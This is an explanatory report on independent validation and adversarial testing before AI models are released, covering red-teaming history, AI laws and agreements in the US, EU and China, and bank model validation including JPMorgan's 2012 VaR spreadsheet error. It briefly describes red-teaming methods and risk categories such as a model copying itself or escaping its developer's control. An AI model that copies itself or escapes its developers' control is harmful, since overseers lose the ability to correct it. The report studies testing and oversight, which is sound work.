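# Independent validation and attack-scenario testing before AI models are deployed

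## What independent validation and attack testing are

Independent validation and attack testing are two checks that an organisation can run on an AI model before deploying it. In independent validation, people who did not build the model review whether it does what its builders claim and where it fails. In attack testing, also called adversarial testing or red teaming, people or programs try to make the model fail, as a hostile user would. Either check can inform the release decision, which is the choice to deploy a model, deploy it with limits, delay it or withhold it. Banks have validated their financial models under supervisors' guidance for more than 25 years. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, promised the US government in 2023 that outsiders would help test them.

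Anyone who relies on these checks needs to know what validation involves in practice, how it works together with attack testing, and whether the two reduce the systems' technical risk. The last question is the hardest to answer, because a company can employ a review team, commission an attack test, file both reports, and still release a model that is as dangerous as it was before.

### The basic terms

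A model is the trained program, and a system is that model plus the filters, tools, instructions and permissions it is used with. Safeguards are anything meant to prevent harm, including some of those additions and any refusals the developer has trained into the model itself. The word "model" has a narrower meaning in banking. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) applies it to complex quantitative methods that turn data into numerical estimates, such as a credit score, and excludes generative AI from its scope.

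The remaining terms can be explained using a front door as an example. The model is the lock, and the system is the whole door as the household uses it, including the frame, the hinges and the spare key hidden outside. Someone evaluates the lock by measuring how much force the bolt withstands. A locksmith who had no part in designing or fitting the lock validates it by examining whether it suits this door and what would make it fail. An inspector audits it by comparing the manufacturer's claims and records with a published standard and signing a conclusion. A hired burglar runs an attack test by following instructions to get inside by midnight without breaking glass, and may use the spare key without ever touching the lock. Those instructions are the start of an attack scenario, which is a written case that names the attacker, the goal, the access and effort available, and what counts as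 success.

People in the field use these terms loosely, and the activities overlap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI models and systems or of the organisations that run them, and verification as confirming that one specific claim is true. An audit may draw on both, but it has to end in assurance that stated information is accurate or that a company meets a standard. Validation also uses evaluations as evidence, and adds a judgement about fitness for a purpose. In banks, "audit" can also refer to the work of an internal department, which generally checks that the validators did their work properly rather than repeating it.

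The term "effective challenge" comes from banking but applies well beyond it. It means critical review by experts who are competent enough to find a model's flaws, independent enough to report them and influential enough to get the model changed.

### Three degrees of independence

Brundage and colleagues argue that developers should not be the only judges of their own work, because they cannot foresee every risk their product creates for others and cohesive teams tend to suppress their own doubts. Developers also want to ship, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside AI companies to narrow their scope or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Several of them work for outside organizations that assess AI developers, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so have a stake in the demand for that work. Bank supervisors and military planners, who had no such stake,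 had reached much the same view years earlier.

Validators can be more or less independent of a model's builders. The least independent is a separate internal team, which has the same employer but does not build the model and, in a sound arrangement, does not report to those who do. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory committee, describes a long-lived example. From the early 1970s, a US Navy programme looked for weaknesses in American ballistic missile submarines that the Soviet Union might exploit. Its staff had access to the details of the submarines and were free to criticise. They reported to a senior official who was outside the submarine programme's management chain and could order corrections. The Board judged the Navy programme a success and attributed its survival partly to these conditions.

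A hired outside body, such as a testing laboratory, a consultancy or a research non-profit, is more independent than an in-house team. Its staff don't depend on the developer for their careers, and if it works with several companies, it can compare them. But it depends on the developer for access. Brundage and colleagues report that AI developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what gets published.

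Government testers have no sales that depend on the result. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both tested frontier models before release, and Brundage and colleagues cite safety issues that the two bodies found and developers addressed before launch. This is evidence that capable outsiders can find problems the developers missed, but it doesn't show how many the outsiders missed. Brundage and colleagues also warn against relying on governments alone, since they may lack the necessary expertise, capacity and speed. Hired outside bodies and government testers are both external evaluators, while "validator" also includes the internal team.

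These degrees are not a ranking from worst to best, because a red team can be too distant as well as too dependent. The Defense Science Board found that some red teams lose their independence because the bureaucracy captures them or because they start guessing what the sponsor wants to hear. Others are so far from the decision, or talk so little with the people they are challenging, that everyone treats them as just another outside critic. An outsider with little access can therefore learn less than an insider with a protected position.

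### Why ordinary testing is not enough

Ordinary testing estimates a system's average performance on the inputs that its builders expect. Attack testing searches for the worst input that someone could find. A system with excellent average performance can still fail badly on that input.

If a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in response to one typical request in a million, a tester who sends it 10,000 typical requests has about a 99 per cent chance of seeing no failures. That result is accurate for typical users, but it does not measure the risk from attackers, who rephrase, combine and retry requests until something works. If the successful wording works reliably, they can reuse it and pass it on to others, and the failure rate for the people using it is close to 100 per cent.

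Attack testing supplements validation, which has traditionally focused mainly on expected conditions. At a bank, for example, validators check whether a model's forecasts matched what later happened and whether its assumptions hold for the bank's actual customers. Such checks are still necessary, because a medical chatbot that gives honest patients wrong doses is dangerous even without an attacker. Finding ordinary errors and finding weaknesses an attacker could exploit require different methods, so passing one kind of test is little evidence that a model would pass the other.

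### Validation in bank supervision

Validation became a formal duty in banking because people had made bad decisions using models. In its bulletin *Model Validation* (2000), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, reported several cases with serious consequences for banks. Decision makers had relied on wrong estimates of price or exposure, or had read too much into a model's results. The bulletin said that in many more cases only luck had prevented large losses. It asked for validators "as independent as possible" from the people who construct the model, and for a written record of their tests and reasons before the model went into use.

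The bulletin also touched on adversarial threats. It warned that staff could alter a model to evade risk limits or hide losses, since a modest change to an assumption about future interest rates can shrink a bank's apparent exposure. This threat came from insiders adjusting the model, whereas red teams usually consider outsiders probing it. Joint guidance from the OCC and the Federal Reserve replaced the bulletin in 2011, and the April 2026 guidance replaced that.

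### Red teaming in war games and computer security

The "red" in red teaming comes from military maps and games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army used in the early nineteenth century, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. Red stood for the Soviet Union in the Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government.

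War games also gave early lessons in how such exercises fail. In May 1942 the Japanese navy spent four days gaming its plan for the Battle of Midway. According to the Defense Science Board's account, the presiding officer, Rear Admiral Ugaki, overruled the umpires when they ruled against the Japanese side. When someone asked how the carrier force would respond if enemy carriers appeared on its flank, as they later did in the battle, the answer was vague, and nobody prepared for the possibility. Officers who thought the plan underestimated the Americans had kept quiet. The game had revealed the decisive weakness, but nobody with the standing to change the plan acted on it.

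By 2003 the Board was using "red team" broadly, to include devil's advocates and independent advisers as well as people playing the enemy. Much of what bankers call validation would count as red teaming in this sense. The narrower meaning, a simulated attack on a technical system, comes more from computer security.

In the 1960s, time-sharing machines began to hold several users' programs in memory at once. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997), a history of computer security in the US military, describes a 1967 conference talk by Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency. Peters argued that programs, and by extension their users, "must be considered to be hostile", so it was not enough to stop one program from accidentally overwriting another. In 1970, a Pentagon task force under Willis Ware of RAND added that operating systems were too large and complex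 for anyone to test every possible set of conditions. Two years later, an Air Force panel reported that "tiger teams", groups of experts who try to break into systems, had succeeded whenever they tried to get around the security controls of existing systems.

Karger and Schell (1974) describe such an attack in *Multics Security Evaluation*. The Air Force wanted one computer to serve Pentagon users with different security clearances and was considering Multics, a time-sharing system supplied by Honeywell. The two officers looked for weaknesses in its hardware, its software and the procedures around it. They describe forging a user's identity, altering the audit trail and planting a trap door, a hidden way back in. From this testing, they concluded that Multics was not secure enough for open use by people at every level of clearance, but that the Air Force could deploy it in a restricted setting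 limited to Secret and Top Secret.

Karger and Schell also stated the method's main weakness, which is that a tiger team can show that vulnerabilities exist but cannot prove that there are none. If an attack fails, the system may be strong, or the team may have been unlucky, short of time or not very good. In the same year, Hollingworth, Glaseman and Hopwood (1974) distinguished between validating what a system does and verifying the claims made for its security in the RAND publication *Security Test and Evaluation Tools*. They called the techniques for examining security "quite primitive".

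The name changed over the following decades. Majumdar and colleagues credit the NSA with pioneering red teams for classified computer systems in the 1980s. Karger and Schell were already using the term "tiger team" in 1974, so the 1990s date that Majumdar and colleagues give for it is too late.

### The White House commitments of 2023

AI red teaming became widely known soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a year, DEF CON, a large hacker conference, had hosted what was then the biggest AI red-teaming exercise. Majumdar and colleagues' working definition of AI red teaming is structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, usually in a controlled environment and with the developer's cooperation. They object that the practice became narrower when it moved from the military to AI. Most AI red teaming, they argue, probes a finished model for bad outputs and neglects both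 the system around the model and the assumptions its builders made before they started.

Outside review and attack testing met in national policy on 21 July 2023. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI would carry out internal and external security testing before releasing their AI systems, with independent experts doing part of the work. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), listed the subjects for special attention:

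- help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- the ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities
- the effects of connecting a model to tools, including control of physical equipment
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- societal harms such as bias and discrimination

The companies also agreed to publish reports with the results of their adversarial testing and to offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who found further weaknesses. The stated reason for the bounties or prizes was that some weaknesses might remain even after robust red teaming.

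The scope was narrower than the announcement suggested. Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than anything already on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. This excluded existing products and any new model that only matched them. Eight more companies joined on 12 September, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September text, changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Under the earlier threshold, companies behind the leaders could have released several generations of models without reaching it.

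The Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) reported that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight. The July text provided for less oversight than that phrase implies. It called for companies to use independent experts in their red teaming, but it did not define independence, specify how much access the experts should have, or assign anyone outside to review a company's own tests. None of the eight commitments required a company to withhold a model that had tested badly.

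## What AI laws and agreements require before release

Since the White House commitments of 2023, the European Union and several US states have written some of the same ideas into law, and the US government has added new voluntary arrangements. Some of these rules require developers to test their models. Others require an outsider to test the model or audit the company, and a few let an outside body stop a release. Rules that require testing of frontier models are becoming common, but no American or European rule requires outside approval before release.

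### General-purpose models in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates frontier models mainly through Article 55. This article covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider, the company that puts the model on the market, must evaluate it with up-to-date methods, conduct and document adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. Article 55 does not require the provider to let outsiders do the adversarial testing.

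The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives more detail on how companies can meet the EU AI Act's requirements. Signing it is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market. It must identify the systemic risks, write scenarios for each, analyse the risks, and decide whether they are acceptable under its own criteria. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the risks again.

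The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, sees the criteria before launch. A signatory must confirm its risk framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and then give the Office an unredacted copy within five business days. But the company still decides what is acceptable. It only has to describe whether and how outsiders such as governments influence its decision to go ahead, other than through the results of external evaluations.

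The Code goes further than Article 55 on outside testing. Appendix 3.5, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models unless they have already shown that the model is comparably safe to one that passed earlier, or they cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exception is realistic while few organisations can do the work, but it means a shortage of evaluators weakens the requirement.

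The evaluators should also get adequate access, which may include the model's internal activity, its written-out reasoning and versions with few safeguards. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) object in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the Code asks for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. So a company and its evaluator could disagree about access without either clearly breaking the Code.

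The duties have applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can demand information, obtain access to a model or have it recalled, and it can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider can release a model without waiting for the Commission to use these powers.

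### High-risk systems in the European Union

The AI Act has separate rules for systems it classes as "high-risk" because of their purpose, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people's credit. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose. Where relevant, this includes resistance to tampered training data and to inputs designed to cause mistakes.

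Article 43 determines who checks compliance. For most uses on the Act's list, including hiring and credit, the provider assesses its own system before selling it. A notified body must check biometric systems, such as face recognition, unless the provider has fully applied the official standards. Notified bodies are independent organisations that national authorities have approved to certify products. AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices, goes through the existing process for those products.

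A notified body can refuse a certificate, and without one the provider cannot lawfully put the product on the market. This power to block release applies to a face-recognition system but not to the frontier model behind a chatbot. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products.

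### Illinois, California and New York

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governing (2026) reported that AI companies backed it. The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

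The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue. The law concerns catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

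By the time it deploys a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved. From 2028, it must also have a published framework that describes how it uses third parties to assess risks and how it reviews those assessments before deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. These provisions do not set a minimum amount of outside testing.

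The annual audit, which also starts in 2028, is a stricter requirement. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result, although it still chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

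This audit covers the company's compliance, including with its own framework, but does not test each model. Audits are scheduled by date rather than by release, so a developer could release several models between them. Because the developer writes the framework, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, a company with lax thresholds could comply with them and receive a clean report.

The Illinois attorney general can sue a developer that skips the audit, misleads the public or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with the minimum revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's sales, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share. The law makes one filing a condition of deploying a frontier model in the state. From 2027, a large developer needs a current disclosure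 statement, which covers its identity, owners and contacts but not the model's safety. The penalty for failing to file it is $1,000 a day.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, use the same size thresholds and also require frameworks and reports at launch. Neither law requires an audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that both require developers to describe how they use third parties, which lets each company decide how much outside testing to do. California's maximum penalty is $1 million, and New York's penalties match those of Illinois.

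Lawyers disagree about how to describe the three laws. Levi and colleagues call them part of an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard, since developers of advanced models operate in these states as well as nationwide. The second description fits the duties to publish and report better, because the definitions and most of the requirements match. Illinois's audit requirement is the main exception, but a developer that commissions the audit will have examined much of what the other two states regulate.

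### The US federal government as user and tester

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, set rules for the government's own use of AI in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. The rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it and have someone in the agency who did not develop it review the case for using it. Agencies had a year to comply, after which they had to stop using any high-impact system that fell short unless a senior official granted a waiver. The memorandum does not stop developers from selling a system that an agency has rejected to other buyers.

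The federal government relies on voluntary testing for frontier models. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after calling off the signing of an earlier version. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days of access to new models, and the final order asked for no more than 30.

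Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), federal agencies develop a classified way to measure how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to "other trusted partners", selected organisations that receive a model early to strengthen their defences. The order sets no penalty for declining and bars using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or approval.

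On 3 August, a White House official said the details of the US government's voluntary AI safety tests were final, but did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The next day, leading developers met officials at the White House and agreed to the arrangement, which the administration does not plan to publish.

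Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources and press reports, which Nolan (2026) draws together in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, without clearly defining either condition. Companies are to submit versions as close to launch-ready as possible. During the review, a secure facility would hold the model, and the developer's own staff would have limited access to it. If reported accurately, this limit on staff access could restrict internal deployment, which most other rules on release do not regulate.

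Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, appear to be outside the framework. They include Chinese models that are nearly as capable as the best American ones, so the US government's voluntary tests may not cover some of the systems that worry officials most.

### The White House Accord and company policies

On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the term his administration now uses for AI. Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 commitments but not this accord.

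*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent board committee oversees everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find. This design is more complete than the 2023 commitments because it specifies who checks whom and who must follow up. But the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

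The accord had no deadlines until December, when the six companies agreed to some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

- by 31 December 2026, form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance

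A company can meet the auditor requirement just by signing a contract with an auditor by the end of December. The agreement sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, and it doesn't require the company to wait for the result before releasing a model.

Developers' own policies also let them decide when external evaluations are warranted. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Google DeepMind as promising such evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI as promising them "when available and feasible".

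### China's filing system

Since August 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before offering the public generative AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The supporting technical standard, first issued in 2024, calls for at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of those sampled. The company can run the assessment itself or hire someone else, and officials also test models before accepting a filing. A service that launches without a filing risks suspension. The rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally. Much of the testing concerns political and other prohibited content, so a model can pass without being shown to resist a skilled attacker seeking help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

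### Objections to government review

Critics of the American testing arrangement object first to its secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants enforceable federal rules, argued in a post on X quoted by Nolan that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only the companies know what is in it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI developers for money, act as assessors, and that the government's standards institute publish the criteria for trusted partners.

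There is good reason to keep the test questions secret. If they were public, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and adversaries could learn which capabilities the government considers most dangerous. But the government could publish the categories of model covered, the rules for choosing trusted partners and what happens after a worrying result without revealing any test questions.

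Others fear that voluntary review will in practice become a licensing requirement. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the order as a step in the right direction. But he warned that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it is in conflict with (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). Anthropic was then in a legal dispute with the administration over a Pentagon contract. TechTarget questions whether companies that sell to federal agencies, or hope to, would really be free to decline review.

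On the day Trump signed the order, the White House said it was not overseeing all new models because that would chill free speech and innovation. The order's ban on mandatory licensing legally supports this statement, but it does not resolve the worry about informal pressure, because a company that depends on federal contracts may take part even if no law requires it to. The secrecy makes this worse, since outsiders cannot see whether officials are treating companies alike. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of a bipartisan bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to do the work where the public can question it. That would make favouritism easier to detect, but it would also make the government's role more formal, which Thierer and Londoño want to avoid.

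The third complaint is that review favours large companies. Nolan reports that only a handful of firms were present when officials discussed the framework. Smaller and open-source developers worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Exclusion could also help these developers, because they face fewer obstacles while they try to catch up.

The complaint is weaker for the state laws. The heaviest duties start at $500 million in revenue, so most small developers are exempt, and the EU's Code allows simplified compliance for smaller companies. A fixed cost such as an annual audit would still weigh more on a company just over the threshold than on Google. The industry may support the Illinois bill because the burden is light, or because large companies expect to bear it more easily than their rivals. Latham & Watkins expect programmes built for California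 and New York to need only modest changes apart from the audit, which suggests that the added burden is small for established developers.

### The rules compared

| Rule or agreement | Who is covered | Testing or review | Who checks | Before release? | Can an outsider block release? | Cost of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk; the Code covers signatories only | Adversarial testing; under the Code, external evaluation with two exceptions | Provider, external evaluators, AI Office | Yes, under the Code | No prior approval; the Commission can order a recall | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
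| EU AI Act, Articles 15 and 43 | Providers of high-risk systems | Accuracy, robustness and security | Usually the provider; a notified body for some biometric systems and regulated products | Yes, once the duties apply | Yes, where a notified body must certify | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, generally whichever is higher |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Risk summaries at launch; annual compliance audit from 2028 | Independent auditor, attorney general | Summaries by launch; audit on a yearly cycle | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
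| California SB 53 | Same thresholds | Published framework and risk summaries | State authorities | Summaries by launch | No | Up to $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Published framework and risk summaries | State authorities | Summaries by launch | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies using high-impact AI | Testing and review by someone outside the development team | The agency | Yes, before the agency's own use | The agency can reject it for its own use only | The agency must stop using the system |
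| Executive Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer | Classified tests of cyber capability | Federal agencies | Yes, for up to 30 days | No | None |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Internal monitoring and an external audit | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | No link to release | No | None in law |
| China's generative AI rules | Public services that could shape opinion | Security assessment and filing | Company or hired assessor, then the regulator | Yes | Yes | Correction orders or suspension |

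## How banks validate a model before using it

Banks follow a more settled procedure for testing models than developers of frontier models, who can largely decide for themselves how to test a model before release. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the US Federal Reserve and OCC and known as SR 11-7, describes this procedure. SR 26-2, which replaced it in April 2026, keeps most of the steps but puts less pressure on banks to follow them.

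Suppose a bank has built a model that estimates how likely a small business is to default on a loan within a year. The bank wants to use it to approve loans and set interest rates, so an error could affect thousands of loans before anyone noticed.

### From inventory to approval

Validation starts with the inventory, the bank's record of the models it is using or developing. An unlisted model is unlikely to get a review.

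The bank then ranks the model by materiality, which under SR 26-2 depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much business depends on the model's output, such as the size of the loan portfolio. Models used to manage financial risk or meet regulatory requirements generally rank above those with other purposes. A simple model can therefore need a thorough review if enough depends on it. The bank may do little more with an immaterial model than list it and watch for wider use, but the default model would rank high.

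Next, the validators review the model's conceptual soundness. They read the developers' documentation and check whether the method suits the purpose, whether the choice of variables makes sense and whether the data represent the bank's own customers. If all the data come from years of low interest rates, the model may fit them well but fail when rates rise, and further tests on the same data would not reveal the problem.

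The validators also re-run the developers' tests to see whether they get the same results, and add tests of their own. In a sensitivity analysis, they change the inputs slightly. If a 1 per cent fall in a firm's revenue doubles its estimated risk of default, the model is probably unstable. In a stress test, they try extreme inputs to find where the model stops working. SR 11-7 also called for process verification, which means checking that the data are accurate, that the code matches the design, and that nobody can change the code without approval and a record. Developers could do some of this work, provided an independent party reviewed it critically.

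Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what actually happened. The best-known form is back-testing, which uses data from a period not used to build the model. If the model gave 5,000 borrowers a 2 per cent chance of default each, it predicted about 100 defaults. If borrowers default independently, the count should fall between about 80 and 120 in 19 cases out of 20, and a count of 150 would be strong evidence against the model. But a recession hits many borrowers at once, so the realistic range is wider, and validators have to judge whether a high count reflects a flaw in the model or an unusually bad year. They also have to wait a year to test a one-year forecast. SR 11-7 therefore recommended early-warning measures, which for this model might include payments missed in the first few months.

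Validators can also compare the model with another one, such as a vendor's model or one that is more accurate but too slow for daily use. A disagreement is a reason to investigate, though the other model may be the one that is wrong. Agreement is only modest evidence that the model is right, since two models built on similar data can make the same mistake. When a bank adjusted an existing model, SR 11-7 recommended testing the old and new versions side by side against actual results. If the new version did no better, it probably needed more work before it replaced the old one.

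The validators then write up their findings, usually grading each problem by severity and giving someone a deadline to fix it. The bank can approve the model, reject it or approve it with conditions, such as a cap on loan size or a rule that a loan officer must review borderline cases. Under SR 11-7, a bank that found significant deficiencies was supposed to keep the model out of use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until it had fixed them, and to reject the model if they could not be fixed.

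Banks start monitoring a model when it goes into use, because customers, products and markets change. If staff such as loan officers often override the model and turn out to be right, it probably needs rebuilding. SR 11-7 called for banks to review each model at least once a year and validate any material change.

### Effective challenge

A bank can complete all these steps and still approve a bad model. Supervisors therefore also look for effective challenge, which requires competence, independence and standing.

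Competent validators understand both the mathematics and the business that will use the model. A statistician who knows nothing about small-business lending could miss that the model treats a farm's seasonal dip in income as a sign of financial distress.

Independence is mainly a matter of incentives. SR 11-7 said that validators should generally have no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in whether it passes. It recommended tying their pay and performance reviews to the quality of their validations. Separate reporting lines could help, but supervisors were to judge independence by validators' actions and the results.

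Validators with standing can take a problem to someone senior enough to have it fixed. SR 11-7 suggested checking for this by asking whether the bank has a record of changing models, or how it uses them, because of validation. If validation has never led to a change, the bank's developers may be unusually good, but more likely the bank doesn't listen to its validators.

The people who use a model can also challenge it, and they often know the business best. But SR 11-7 warned that they are less likely to question a result that benefits them. Nine months later, JPMorgan Chase approved a model whose results benefited its users.

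### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

In 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that borrowers will default. The bank's management task force and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations each published a report in 2013 on what went wrong.

The office measured its risk partly by value at risk, or VaR. A one-day VaR of $100 million at the 95 per cent level means the portfolio should lose more than $100 million on only one trading day in 20. In January 2012, the office's rising VaR pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit for several days. The office was already developing a new model, which it expected to give lower figures. The bank's Model Review Group, which was separate from the office, approved the model at the end of the month, and the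 office's VaR fell by about half. During the first quarter, the office roughly tripled the net size of the portfolio, to about $157 billion.

The model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and staff copied data between them by hand. One step calculated the relative change in certain rates, including the default rates implied by market prices. The developer meant to divide the difference between the new and old rates by their average, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the correct result was 10 divided by 105, or 9.5 per cent, but the spreadsheet gave 10 divided by 210, or 4.8 per cent. The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so every change came out at half its correct size. The task force concluded that the error had probably made the market look half as volatile as it was.

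It is unclear how much of the fall in VaR came from this error. The office thought the old model was too conservative, so the new method would probably have given lower figures even without the error.

The reviewers had described the manual process as "error prone" and made its automation part of an action plan, but neither they nor the office's risk managers checked whether anyone had followed through. The task force also found that the office had pressed for quick approval because of the limit breach, and that this pressure may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook operational flaws.

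Process verification should have caught the error. A validator who took two rates and worked out the change by hand would have got an answer twice the spreadsheet's. A review of conceptual soundness could not have caught the error, because the intended formula was correct, and re-running the developer's tests in the same spreadsheets would have reproduced it.

Back-testing was the next chance to catch the error. If losses follow a normal bell curve and a model reports half the true VaR, losses will exceed the reported figure on about one day in five instead of one in 20. Over 60 trading days, that means about 12 breaches instead of three, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. The reviewers did only limited back-testing because the office lacked the records of past positions needed for a fuller test, and they could have withheld approval for that reason alone.

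The most visible warning, which everyone involved could see, was that measured risk was half what it had been under the old model, even though the portfolio had not shrunk by half. A sceptical reviewer would have asked the office to explain each part of the difference, but the office had wanted a lower figure and had little reason to question it.

JPMorgan went back to the old model in May and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. It discovered the division error only after deciding to switch back. Without a correct figure, the bank lost one of its clearest warnings while the position was growing fastest. That warning might not have stopped the trades, since the office breached its various risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, according to the Senate report.

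SR 11-7 already covered most of what went wrong at JPMorgan. It warned that spreadsheets were particularly prone to model risk, and it recommended back-testing, controls on code, and comparisons between old and new models. JPMorgan also had a separate review team that could reject models, but the team approved this one despite finding a serious weakness.

### What American supervisors changed in 2026

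SR 26-2 is shorter and leaves more to each bank's judgement. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes it as a shift toward a more flexible, principles-based approach. The main differences are these:

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates using statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | Complex methods only; excludes simple arithmetic, such as in spreadsheets, and software that only follows fixed rules |
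| Banks it is meant for | All supervised banks, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
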